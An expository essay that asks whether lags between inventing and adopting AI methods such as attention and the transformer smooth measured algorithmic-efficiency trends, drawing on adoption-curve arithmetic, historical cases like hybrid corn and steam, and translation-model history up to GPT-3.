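# How delays between invention and use turn AI breakthroughs into gradual efficiency gains

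## Inventions, efficiency and the time between them

AI systems improve partly because developers use more computing power to build them, and partly because researchers find better methods, which make the same computing power go further. Better methods appear at identifiable times. For example, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, in a 2017 paper. Measured improvement in efficiency looks much more gradual. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and summarised the period with one steady rate, with the computing power needed for a given level of performance halving about every eight months.

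A minor improvement could go unnoticed in a trend like that, but Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was worth nearly two years of average progress, and their headline rate still stays constant through 2017. Some of the steadiness comes from their method, since they fitted an equation in which progress is a constant exponential. Even so, most accounts now describe progress as steady. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats the eight-month figure, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, find it somewhat surprising that better algorithms have delivered steady exponential gains for a decade, much as better hardware has.

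One explanation is that an invention takes time to have its full effect after publication. Someone has to make the idea work, and developers have to adopt it and use it at a scale where it helps. If these steps take years and finish at different times in different places, a sudden discovery could appear in the measurements as a gradual improvement.

### Training, compute and loss

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text (a "token", which is a word or part of one). Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly feeding the network text and adjusting the parameters so that its predictions improve. The long first stage, called pretraining, uses a huge body of general text. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

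Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The largest training runs have now likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much, based on figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Loss is a measure of prediction error. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, 10% gives 2.30, and 100% gives zero. The loss is the average over many tokens, so lower is better. Predicting text well is not the same as doing a job well, but *Measuring model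 capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

A scaling law is a formula that connects loss to the size of the training run. The one Ho and colleagues started from, which Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra error from a finite model and finite data, and the constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to real training runs. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Returns diminish. If α were 0.3, doubling the parameters would shrink the middle term by only about a fifth. The formula predicts what an old method would have achieved with more compute, so it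 can be used to express the value of a new method in units of compute.

### Putting a number on a better method

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. To compare two methods, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed to match the old one. If the old method needs 8 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5 and the new one needs 2 × 10²¹, the compute-equivalent gain is 4. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the measure as a common scale for improvements that are otherwise hard to compare, such as better prompting and teaching a model to use a web browser.

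A developer can also use the gain to improve performance. If it keeps the budget at 8 × 10²¹ FLOP and switches to the new method, it gets a result that the old method would have needed 32 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls that larger number "effective compute," which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

The example assumes that the gain is 4 at both sizes, but it could differ between them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method with compute C. The gain is scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C. Otherwise, the method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. An invention whose gain rises with compute can look unimpressive in its first paper and become important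 years later, even if nobody improves it.

Most estimates of "algorithmic" progress cannot separate better methods from better training data, as Ho and colleagues say of their own, and the contribution from data may be large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination they could make of yearly model designs with yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain and the newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. These were small runs tested on fairly easy benchmarks, and Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in big models. They also think the main contribution of better designs may have been to make large runs possible, by keeping training from breaking down as runs grew. Even so, part of the smooth trend may have little to do with inventions like the transformer.

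### Three lags

"The time it takes for an invention to matter" covers at least three different waits.

- **Development lag** is the time from the first statement of an idea to a version that beats existing methods.
- **Adoption lag** is the time from a working version to its use in a given developer's models.
- **Scale-up lag** is the time from a working version to training runs large enough to show most of its benefit.

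The transformer's main ingredient is attention, a mechanism that lets a network pick out the relevant parts of its input. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it for machine translation in 2014, as *Transformers & GPT Architecture* recounts. Vaswani and colleagues built an entire network out of it in 2017, a development lag of three years. The Royal Institution's *10 AI milestones of the last 10 years* dates OpenAI's first GPT model to 2018, so OpenAI's adoption lag was one year. If GPT-3 in 2020 was the first run large enough to show most of the benefit, the scale-up lag was three years. The three lags add up to seven years, but the whole process took six (2014 to 2020) because adoption and scale-up both start from the 2017 working version and overlap.

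Each of these dates involves a judgement. Attention was already useful in 2014 as an addition to recurrent networks, which read text one token after another. The three years are the wait for a network made of attention alone. The choice of GPT-3 is debatable too, because people in the field did not know how much benefit was still to come. In an oral history from Quanta Magazine (2025), the researcher Sam Bowman recalls a background assumption that transformers would not get much better than BERT, an early Google model, without new breakthroughs, but Bowman came to think that scale was the main input. A scale-up lag is visible only after someone has paid for the large training run.

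The measured delay between invention and use depends a good deal on which events are chosen. The *Timeline of AI and language models* dates Google's use of BERT in its search engine to October 2019, which is a reasonable date for the transformer's entry into everyday use. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* instead chooses ChatGPT, in 2022, as the first commercially successful transformer-based project.

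| Event taken as the impact | Years since attention (2014) | Years since the transformer (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 4 | 1 |
| BERT in Google Search (2019) | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 6 | 3 |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 8 | 5 |

So the delay was between one and eight years. The product rows are the least helpful for studying efficiency trends. When a chatbot succeeds depends on its interface, its price and its training after pretraining, none of which changes how much compute the transformer saves. What matters is the effect on the frontier, meaning the best performance, or the least compute for a given performance, that any model has achieved by a given date. The frontier can move well before the public notices.

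The starting point is just as hard to choose, since almost every invention has a precursor. Someone could make lags seem to shrink by measuring an old invention from its earliest precursor to its most famous product, and a new one from its first working version to its first use. A fair comparison has to use the same kind of starting event and the same kind of ending event for both inventions.

### The claim and its rival

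The claim to be tested is that lags between invention and use make real breakthroughs look gradual, and that these lags are shrinking. On this view, methods like the transformer brought large, sudden gains in principle, but development, adoption and scaling spread those gains over years.

The smoothing is at least arithmetically possible. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is 7.2, or a factor of about 1.9 a year if spread evenly over three years. If required compute halves every eight months, efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.8 a year, so the transformer would fit within the trend and leave a factor of about 1.5 a year for everything else. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. At the top of that range, the transformer's gain would exceed the entire trend even when spread over three years,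 at a factor of about 3.6 a year.

A delay can also concentrate gains instead of spreading them out. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A forum user, gw (2026), guesses in *gw's Shortform* that the cause was mundane. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and when it finally succeeded, the gains from two years of research arrived at once. If so, the delay stored up gradual progress and released it as a jump. The loss curve also combines the effects of better methods and larger runs, which is why Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against compute.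 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it.

Lags between invention and use may be shrinking. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the leading developers have now scaled up and own the large computers they need. A developer willing to bet on a new method could give it an enormous training run almost immediately by redirecting spare computing capacity. If that is right, and if lags are what smoothed past progress, then the smoothness belonged to a period when large computers still had to be built, and the next breakthrough as large as the transformer might appear in the data as a sudden jump.

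The main rival explanation is that efficiency rises smoothly because it is the sum of many small improvements whose irregular timing averages out. Genewein and colleagues believe something close to this.

### What forecasters have at stake

Forecasters who extrapolate AI progress usually assume that algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate. Genewein and colleagues, for example, multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. They round the product down to 10 and project a ten-billion-fold increase in effective compute over a decade.

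Small differences in the yearly rate of algorithmic improvement compound into very large ones. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" report, perhaps the best-known forecast of its time, centred its estimate for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra got much of the model right but assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%. Over ten years, the lower rate gives a factor of 14 and the higher one a factor of 59,000. Tom Davidson's later version of the model gave a date of 2043, which moved to 2030 when John Crox updated the figures for algorithms and for growth in compute.

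That mistake was about the size of the rate, whereas lags raise the question of whether to extrapolate a steady rate at all. If many small improvements produce the trend, it should continue for as long as researchers keep finding them, and shorter delays would only bring each one forward a little. If instead delays have been smoothing out a few large jumps, and those delays are disappearing, a forecast could be right about the ten-year average and still be badly wrong about any particular year.

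Sudden efficiency gains are also hard for regulators to plan for. Some proposals for governing AI apply to any training run above a fixed amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that this threshold has to come down as algorithms improve, and cites estimates of improvement from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a government planned to cut the threshold to a third of its level every year, a single method that brought a sevenfold gain all at once would put the schedule nearly two years behind.

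## When a delay smooths a trend and when it only shifts it

Suppose ten AI developers all start using a new training method exactly three years after its publication, and the method cuts the compute they need by a factor of ten. The delay postpones the tenfold jump in their efficiency by three years without making it smaller or more gradual. A delay makes the rise gradual only if developers wait for different lengths of time, or if the method keeps improving after they adopt it.

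Smoothness therefore depends on how much the delays vary, which the typical delay does not show. *Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021) summarises Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. The time until half of the firms had adopted an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. That average could be the same whether all the firms switched in the same month or one by one over decades. Mansfield found that they switched gradually, in many cases over twenty years or more.

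### The arithmetic of an adoption curve

Efficiency gains multiply, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. Let E(t) be the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency at time t, averaged over all developers. Invention i appears at time t_i and has a compute-equivalent gain of G_i, so the size of its jump is J_i = ln G_i. Let F(s) be the adoption curve, the share of developers using an invention s years after it appears. Then

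E(t) = Σ J_i F(t − t_i)

where Σ means a sum over all inventions. An invention that nobody uses yet adds nothing, and one that everybody uses adds its full J_i. If all developers wait equally long, F goes from 0 to 1 in a single step and so does the gain.

Real adoption curves usually look like a stretched S, and the standard formula for that shape is the logistic curve:

F(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − m)))

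Here m is the time until half have adopted, and k is the steepness. The slope of this curve is kF(1 − F), which peaks at k/4 when F = ½. An invention's peak contribution to the growth of E is therefore Jk/4. This peak does not depend on m, because changing m only shifts the curve in time.

Steepness is easier to picture as a rise time, the number of years adoption takes to go from 10% to 90%. The curve passes 10% at (ln 9)/k years before the midpoint and 90% the same number of years after it, so the rise time is 2(ln 9)/k, or about 4.4/k.

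Mansfield explained the S shape by contagion. People learn of an innovation from those who already use it, so adoption is fastest when there are plenty of users to learn from and plenty of non-users left to persuade. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David 2003) gets the same curve from adopters who are fully informed from the start. In the original example, a mechanical reaper paid for itself only on a farm above a certain size, and as that threshold fell, smaller farms bought one. The steepness k is then the speed at which the threshold falls multiplied by a measure of how alike the adopters are. David points out that identical firms would all choose the same date, as the ten developers above do.

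In the next example, a method with a tenfold gain arrives while everything else improves efficiency threefold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues assume. The table gives the growth in average efficiency for each year around the midpoint of adoption.

| Year (0 is centred on the midpoint) | Everyone adopts at once | Rise time of six months | Rise time of four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.3× |
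| −2 | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.8× |
| −1 | 3.0× | 3.1× | 4.8× |
| 0 | 30× | 28× | 5.6× |
| +1 | 3.0× | 3.1× | 4.8× |
| +2 | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.8× |
| +3 | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.3× |

Six months of staggering makes almost no difference to yearly data. Even in the best case, when the midpoint falls on New Year's Day, the jump splits into two consecutive years of about 9.5× growth, far above the usual trend. With four years of staggering, growth never quite reaches double its normal rate, but it still visibly rises and then falls. Keeping the peak within a quarter of the background rate, at 3.75× a year or less, would require a rise time of more than eleven years, which is longer than the transformer has existed.

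The background trend presumably consists of inventions too. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb to show that a single invention raises productivity growth only while its use is spreading. Longer-lasting growth comes from a series of overlapping effects of this kind. Delays change how much growth fluctuates but not its long-run average, which is the number of inventions per year times the average J. If equally large inventions arrive at random, the typical fluctuation in the growth rate, as a fraction of its average, is about 0.86/√n. Here n is the number of inventions per year times the rise time in years, which is roughly how many inventions are partway through adoption at once.

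If the threefold yearly trend came entirely from inventions that each improved efficiency tenfold, one would have to arrive about every two years. With a four-year rise time, about two would be in progress at once, and the growth rate would typically differ from its average by about 60%. If each invention improved efficiency only 1.5-fold, nearly three would have to arrive every year, about eleven would be in progress at once, and the typical difference would fall to 26%. Slow adoption and a large supply of small inventions both smooth a trend by increasing the overlap between inventions, so we can't tell from a smooth average which of them is responsible.

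### The average and the frontier

Staggered adoption smooths the average across developers but not the frontier, which depends on whoever is ahead. If a method delivers its full tenfold gain to anyone who uses it, the first leading developer to adopt it improves the record tenfold, even if the others take a decade to follow. With twenty equally advanced developers and a rise time of four years, the first adopts when the curve is at about 5%, 2.7 years before the midpoint. The frontier makes its entire jump at that point, when the average has barely moved.

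The frontier does not always jump when the first developer adopts a breakthrough, because that developer may not be a leader. A tenfold gain equals about two years of progress at threefold a year, so a developer that was three years behind would still be behind after adopting. If the frontier means the best performance at any cost, the size of the training run also matters, and a university group with a thousandth of the leader's compute will not set a record with a tenfold gain. In these cases the record jumps only when the first large, up-to-date developer adopts the breakthrough, so this delay also shifts the jump without smoothing it.

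The frontier improves smoothly only if the leading user's gain from a method grows over time. This happens if early versions of the method are weak and take years to improve, or if the gain depends on scale and developers reach large scales gradually. The same arithmetic then applies to the frontier, with F as the share of the eventual gain that the best version has reached. A method that goes from 10% to 90% of its potential in four years produces the right-hand column of the table even if only one developer ever uses it. David builds a related effect into the model by letting a new technique improve as more firms use it, and finds that stronger learning of this kind delays the peak in productivity growth.

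The type of average also affects when growth peaks. David measures an industry's productivity as total output divided by total labour. If half of the output comes from a method that is ten times as efficient, the other half still uses most of the resources, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Averaging the logarithms of the two efficiencies instead gives a 3.2-fold rise. With a tenfold gain, industry-wide productivity grows fastest when adoption reaches 76%, while the log average grows fastest at 50%.

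Published trends in AI efficiency mix two measures, the average and the frontier. Ho and colleagues fitted their trend to so many models that it probably falls somewhere between the two. Staggered adoption could explain some of that trend's smoothness, but it could not explain a smooth series of efficiency records.

### Corn, electric motors and steam

Hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, is the classic case of staggered adoption. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) puts its yield advantage at 15 to 20%. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) reports that hybrids' share of Iowa's corn land rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. A logistic curve through those two points has a steepness of about 1 and a rise time of about 4.4 years. By the Jk/4 rule, hybrids raised Iowa's average yield by 3.5 to 4.5% a year when adoption was fastest. Individual farms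 also switched gradually, since almost no farmer planted only hybrids on the first try.

The country as a whole took much longer. Parts of Iowa reached 10% adoption in 1936, while parts of Alabama got there only after 1948. Southern farmers were later partly because, as Griliches explains, breeders had to develop new hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. David notes that pooling the states would give a far more drawn-out curve than any one state's. If equal areas of corn land had started in each of the twelve years and then followed Iowa's curve, the peak national contribution would have been about 1.5% a year with a 20% advantage, a third of Iowa's. That figure is a smooth average, though, and the best corn land had most of its gain by 1940.

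Factory electrification also had a long delay, and it ended in a surge. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), American factories probably began using electric motors in 1883, and by 1929 motors supplied about 78% of the power that drove machinery. Steam engines had driven the machines through belts from long shafts under the ceiling, and the early motors changed little because owners used them to turn the same shafts. The larger benefits came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

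David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

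A fixed gain per factory cannot produce this pattern. Manufacturing productivity rose by 76% in the 1920s. If the additional 30 percentage points of electrification had caused all of that rise, the previous 50 points would have multiplied productivity by about 2.6 before 1919 at the same rate of gain, or by 1.7 with David's type of average. Productivity actually grew by less than 1% a year over those thirty years, which multiplies it by at most 1.35. Either electrification became more valuable per factory, or something else raised productivity in the 1920s.

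David and Wright give much of the credit for the 1920s productivity surge to redesigned factories, but they warn that a purely technological explanation is inadequate. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, and employers raised their hiring standards. Replacing a serviceable old factory had seldom been worthwhile, but utility power became much cheaper after 1914–17, and good conditions for investment in the 1920s allowed many firms to build new plants in the same years. Because so many delays ended together, the gains arrived as a surge, with productivity growth speeding up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

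Steam is the best historical example of a frontier that moved slowly. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates that steam, including railways, added 0.01% a year to British labour productivity growth in 1760–1800, 0.02% in 1800–30, 0.20% in 1830–50, 0.38% in 1850–70 and 0.21% in 1870–1910. At these rates, only about 5% of steam's total contribution came before 1830, and about three quarters came after 1850. Crafts puts the lag after Watt at about 80 years in this working paper, and places the peak about a hundred years after the invention in the published version (Crafts, 2004).

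Part of the reason was slow adoption, since water wheels remained cheaper for many purposes and steam did not match water as a source of power until 1830. But the engines were also inefficient. For the same amount of work, the Newcomen engines that preceded Watt's burned 30 pounds of coal and Watt's burned 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century, and very high pressure cut it to 2 by the early twentieth. On a logarithmic scale, Watt's improvement was about a third of the total. The rest took more than a century of work on boilers, materials and the theory of heat, so even someone who always owned the best engine available would have seen gradual gains.

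### Where AI research differs

Corn yields and factory productivity are averages over many farms and firms, whereas only a few developers train the largest AI models. If there were five, even their average would rise in steps, growing by a factor of about 1.6 each time one of them adopted a tenfold improvement. These developers also have fairly similar chips, staff and training data. In David's model, similar adopters switch at nearly the same time, which makes the adoption curve steep.

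The causes of delay also differ, which makes long, staggered adoption less likely in AI than it was in farming or manufacturing. A factory owner whose shafts and belts still worked had a reason to keep them for decades, but AI developers train new models from scratch every year or so, and much of their hardware can run a new method as well as an old one. Hybrid corn bred for Iowa was little use in Alabama, while a published training method can work in any laboratory with the compute and skill to run it.

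The size of a gain relative to the trend also matters. Hybrid corn's 20% was a large gain for farmers, but AI efficiency that triples every year improves by 20% in two months. Delays are therefore needed to explain a smooth trend only for the few inventions whose gains equal a year or more of ordinary progress.

For those inventions, Watt's engine is a more useful precedent than hybrid corn, because weak early versions can slow even the leading user. The comparison holds only if the first versions of major AI methods were weak, or if developers needed years of larger training runs to get most of the benefit.

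## From idea to large system: attention and diffusion models

Attention took six years to go from a modest translation program to GPT-3. Diffusion, the method behind most of today's image generators, took seven years to go from a theoretical paper to software anyone could use. Both methods were weak at first, as Watt's engine was, and whether the smoothing explanation holds depends on why they took so long to improve. If the original idea lacked only compute or users, it was one large invention with a delayed effect. If people first had to invent other things, several smaller inventions arrived in turn, and progress would have been fairly gradual even with immediate adoption.

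### Attention inside a recurrent network

In 2014 the newest kind of machine translator consisted of two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence one word at a time, updating a list of numbers (a vector) as it went, and a decoder wrote the translation from the final vector. That vector had a fixed length, so long sentences lost a lot of detail. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) reported that feeding in the source sentences backwards raised the BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6, apparently because this put the opening words of the two sentences close together. BLEU measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100, and a gain of one or two points is respectable.

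Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, gave the decoder access to the whole source sentence. Their encoder keeps a vector h_j for each source word j. Before the decoder writes word i, a small network compares the decoder's current state with each h_j and produces a score e_ij. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the vectors:

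α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

If three source words score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the decoder works mostly from the first word. Training adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model, so nobody has to label which words correspond. Alex Graves had used a similar mechanism to generate handwriting in 2013, but that version could only move forwards through the text, which prevents the reordering that translation needs.

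In English-to-French translation, the network with attention scored 26.75 and a comparable network without it scored 17.82, after roughly 110 hours of training each on one graphics processor (GPU). Moses, a standard system that pieced translations together from a table of phrases, still did better, scoring 33.30. More than doubling the training time raised the new network's score only to 28.45. Part of the problem was that its vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most common words in each language, which extra compute alone would not have changed. On sentences without unknown words, the longer-trained network scored 36.15 and Moses 35.63.

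Google's engineers solved that problem and several others before they put attention into a product. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) attributes the poor record of neural translators to slowness, trouble with rare words and a tendency to leave parts of a sentence untranslated. The engineers split rare words into fragments ("feud" became "fe" and "ud") so that a limited vocabulary could cover any text. They also used residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. Without these connections, stacked recurrent networks worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight. Low-precision arithmetic made the finished system fast enough to use, and penalizing translations that neglected source words reduced omissions.

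Google's neural translation system scored 38.95 BLEU on English to French, and in human ratings it made about 60% fewer errors than the company's phrase-based system. In September 2016, Le and Schuster announced in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* that the neural system was handling all Chinese-to-English traffic on Google Translate's web and mobile apps, about 18 million translations a day.

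Training the English-to-French model took about six days on 96 GPUs. That is roughly 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around forty times the compute of the longest run by Bahdanau and colleagues. Attention models therefore used both more compute and new ideas in 2016 than in 2014, and the published scores do not cleanly separate the two effects.

### Training without recurrence

A recurrent network is slow to train because each hidden state depends on the previous one. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a computer can look up the vectors for all the words at once, but it has to compute the hidden states in order. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, is also sequential. A 50-word sentence therefore needs 50 consecutive steps per layer, however many processors are available. Wu and colleagues had already compromised their design to get around this. For example, they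 let only the first encoder layer process the sentence in both directions. The later layers worked in one direction, so each could pass its first results to the next before finishing the sentence.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the chain altogether. In their transformer, each word attends to the other words of its own sentence, which is called self-attention. From each word's vector, a layer computes a query, a key and a value. The score for a pair of words is the product of one word's query with the other's key, and the scores determine how much of each value goes into a word's new vector. For a whole sentence at once, this is

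Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of a query. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming so large that training stalls.

Each pair's score is independent of the others, so a GPU can compute them all in one matrix multiplication. The formula doesn't account for word order, so the model adds a position code to each word's vector. The decoder can also train on all positions at once, because the correct translation is already known and a mask hides the later words. When translating a new sentence, the trained model still has to produce one word at a time.

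A drawback of self-attention is that the number of word pairs it compares grows with the square of the sentence's length. For n words and vectors of length m, a self-attention layer needs on the order of n²m operations and a recurrent layer nm². With 50 words and vectors of length 512, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer. It needs more only when the number of words exceeds the vector length.

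Vaswani and colleagues compared their models with the best rivals on two standard tests. An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained models.

| Translator | English–German BLEU | FLOP | English–French BLEU | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 system (with extra tuning) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional network (ConvS2S) | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
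| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Ensemble of ConvS2S models | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English to German, the base transformer beat the best single rival with a sixth of the compute. On English to French, the big one did so with a fifth. Because the transformers also scored higher, the compute-equivalent gains were presumably larger than six and five, which fits the estimate of 7.2 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later made for language models. The effect on the frontier depended on how one measured it. The French quality record rose by only half a point, but the compute behind it fell about fiftyfold. (Elsewhere in the paper the French score is 41.0, which would be slightly below the best ensemble.)

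The transformer accounts for less of these savings than it appears to. The figures multiply training time by each GPU's typical speed, so they include time when a recurrent network leaves a processor partly idle. The transformer was also introduced with a set of training techniques that competing models lacked.

Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) applied those techniques to a recurrent network in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They added multi-head attention, which runs several attention calculations side by side; layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to keep training stable; and label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. They also made all the processors update the model in step, starting with a low learning rate. The improved recurrent network scored 41.00 on English to French and 28.49 on English to German, compared with 40.73 and 27.94 for their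 big transformer and 38.95 and 24.67 for Google's 2016 design.

The recurrent network used 1.7 to 2 times as much GPU time as the transformer, but slightly fewer operations per example (28.1 billion against 31.2 billion). On English to French, both models went through the training data a little over eight times. So at this size, removing recurrence saved a good deal of GPU time but hardly any FLOP. Most of the transformer's lead over earlier systems seems to have come from techniques that also worked in a recurrent network. Some, such as multi-head attention, were new in 2017, while layer normalisation dated from 2016 and label smoothing from 2015. The comparison covers only translation models with under 400 million parameters, and the transformer's advantage may be larger in bigger models.

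An attention-only network would therefore have been hard to build in 2014. When Chen and colleagues removed layer normalisation, training broke down in both designs, and residual connections became standard only after 2015. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers mainly lacked further ideas, not compute. The base transformer trained in twelve hours on eight GPUs, using about as much compute as the longest run by Bahdanau and colleagues in 2014. With that budget, it scored 38.1 on English-to-French translation, compared with 28.45 for the 2014 network, although some of the difference comes from vocabulary.

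### Translation services kept half of the old design

In June 2020, three years after the transformer appeared, Caswell and Liang (2020) announced in *Recent Advances in Google Translate* that Google had replaced Translate's recurrent 2016 system with a transformer encoder and a recurrent decoder. Google's research suggested that most of the transformer's quality came from the encoder. Chen and colleagues had found the same in 2018. Their transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12 on English to French, while a recurrent encoder with a transformer decoder scored 39.92. The recurrent decoder was also much faster in use, because a decoder produces one word at a time and so can't benefit from the parallelism that speeds up a transformer's training.

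Microsoft took a similar route. In November 2017, five months after the transformer paper, Microsoft (2017) was still extending LSTMs, the most common type of recurrent network, to its speech translation. A year later Microsoft (2018) brought results from its research systems into production for Chinese and German. Microsoft's *Neural Machine Translation Enabling Human Parity Innovations In the Cloud* (2019) describes the next version, which paired a transformer encoder with a simplified recurrent decoder and covered nine languages besides English. The engineers trained this small model to imitate a larger one and found that the recurrent decoder did not reduce quality. The service that lets customers train their own translators moved from LSTMs to the transformer-based design only between August and November 2020, according to Microsoft (2020).

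So production translation still relied partly on recurrent networks in 2020, and it is unclear when Google dropped its recurrent decoder. Yao announced in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (December 2025) that Google's Gemini models had begun to translate text between English and nearly 20 languages for users in the United States and India.

This kind of staggered adoption smooths an average. The change reached different languages and products in different years, and only half of the network changed at first. Average quality on Google Translate rose by 5 BLEU points with the 2020 update, but Caswell and Liang also credit cleaner data, synthetic training examples and a single model shared among many languages. The staggered adoption did not slow the frontier, which had moved in 2017. The companies also had a reason to keep the recurrent decoder,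 which suited their purpose better at the time.

### From translation to ChatGPT

The transformer was next used for general language modelling. Predicting the next word with a neural network was already an old idea, which *A History of Large Language Models* traces to a 2003 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The paper's full impact came about a decade later because neural networks were so hard to train when it was published.

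| Model | Date | What was new | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, big | June 2017 | A translator built from attention | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Transformer pretraining on general text, then training on each task | About 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT, large | October 2018 | Filling in hidden words from the context on both sides | About 5 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Doing tasks without training on them | About 2 × 10²¹ |
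| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt | 3.1 × 10²³ |

With GPT-1, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI set new records on nine of the twelve language tasks they tried. A system called ELMo had used pretraining with recurrent networks a few months earlier, so pretraining did not depend on the transformer. Google's BERT later raised the record on GLUE, a collection of language tests, by 7.7 points to 80.5. These gains came from a new network, a new way of using it and several times more compute, so they can't all be credited to attention.

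The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was much closer to pure scaling, and it is the best candidate in this history for a single invention that needed only a large enough training run. The two models had nearly the same design, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters where GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and it trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that gives the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in the table. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 63% to 76%, and to 86% when GPT-3 saw a few examples first.

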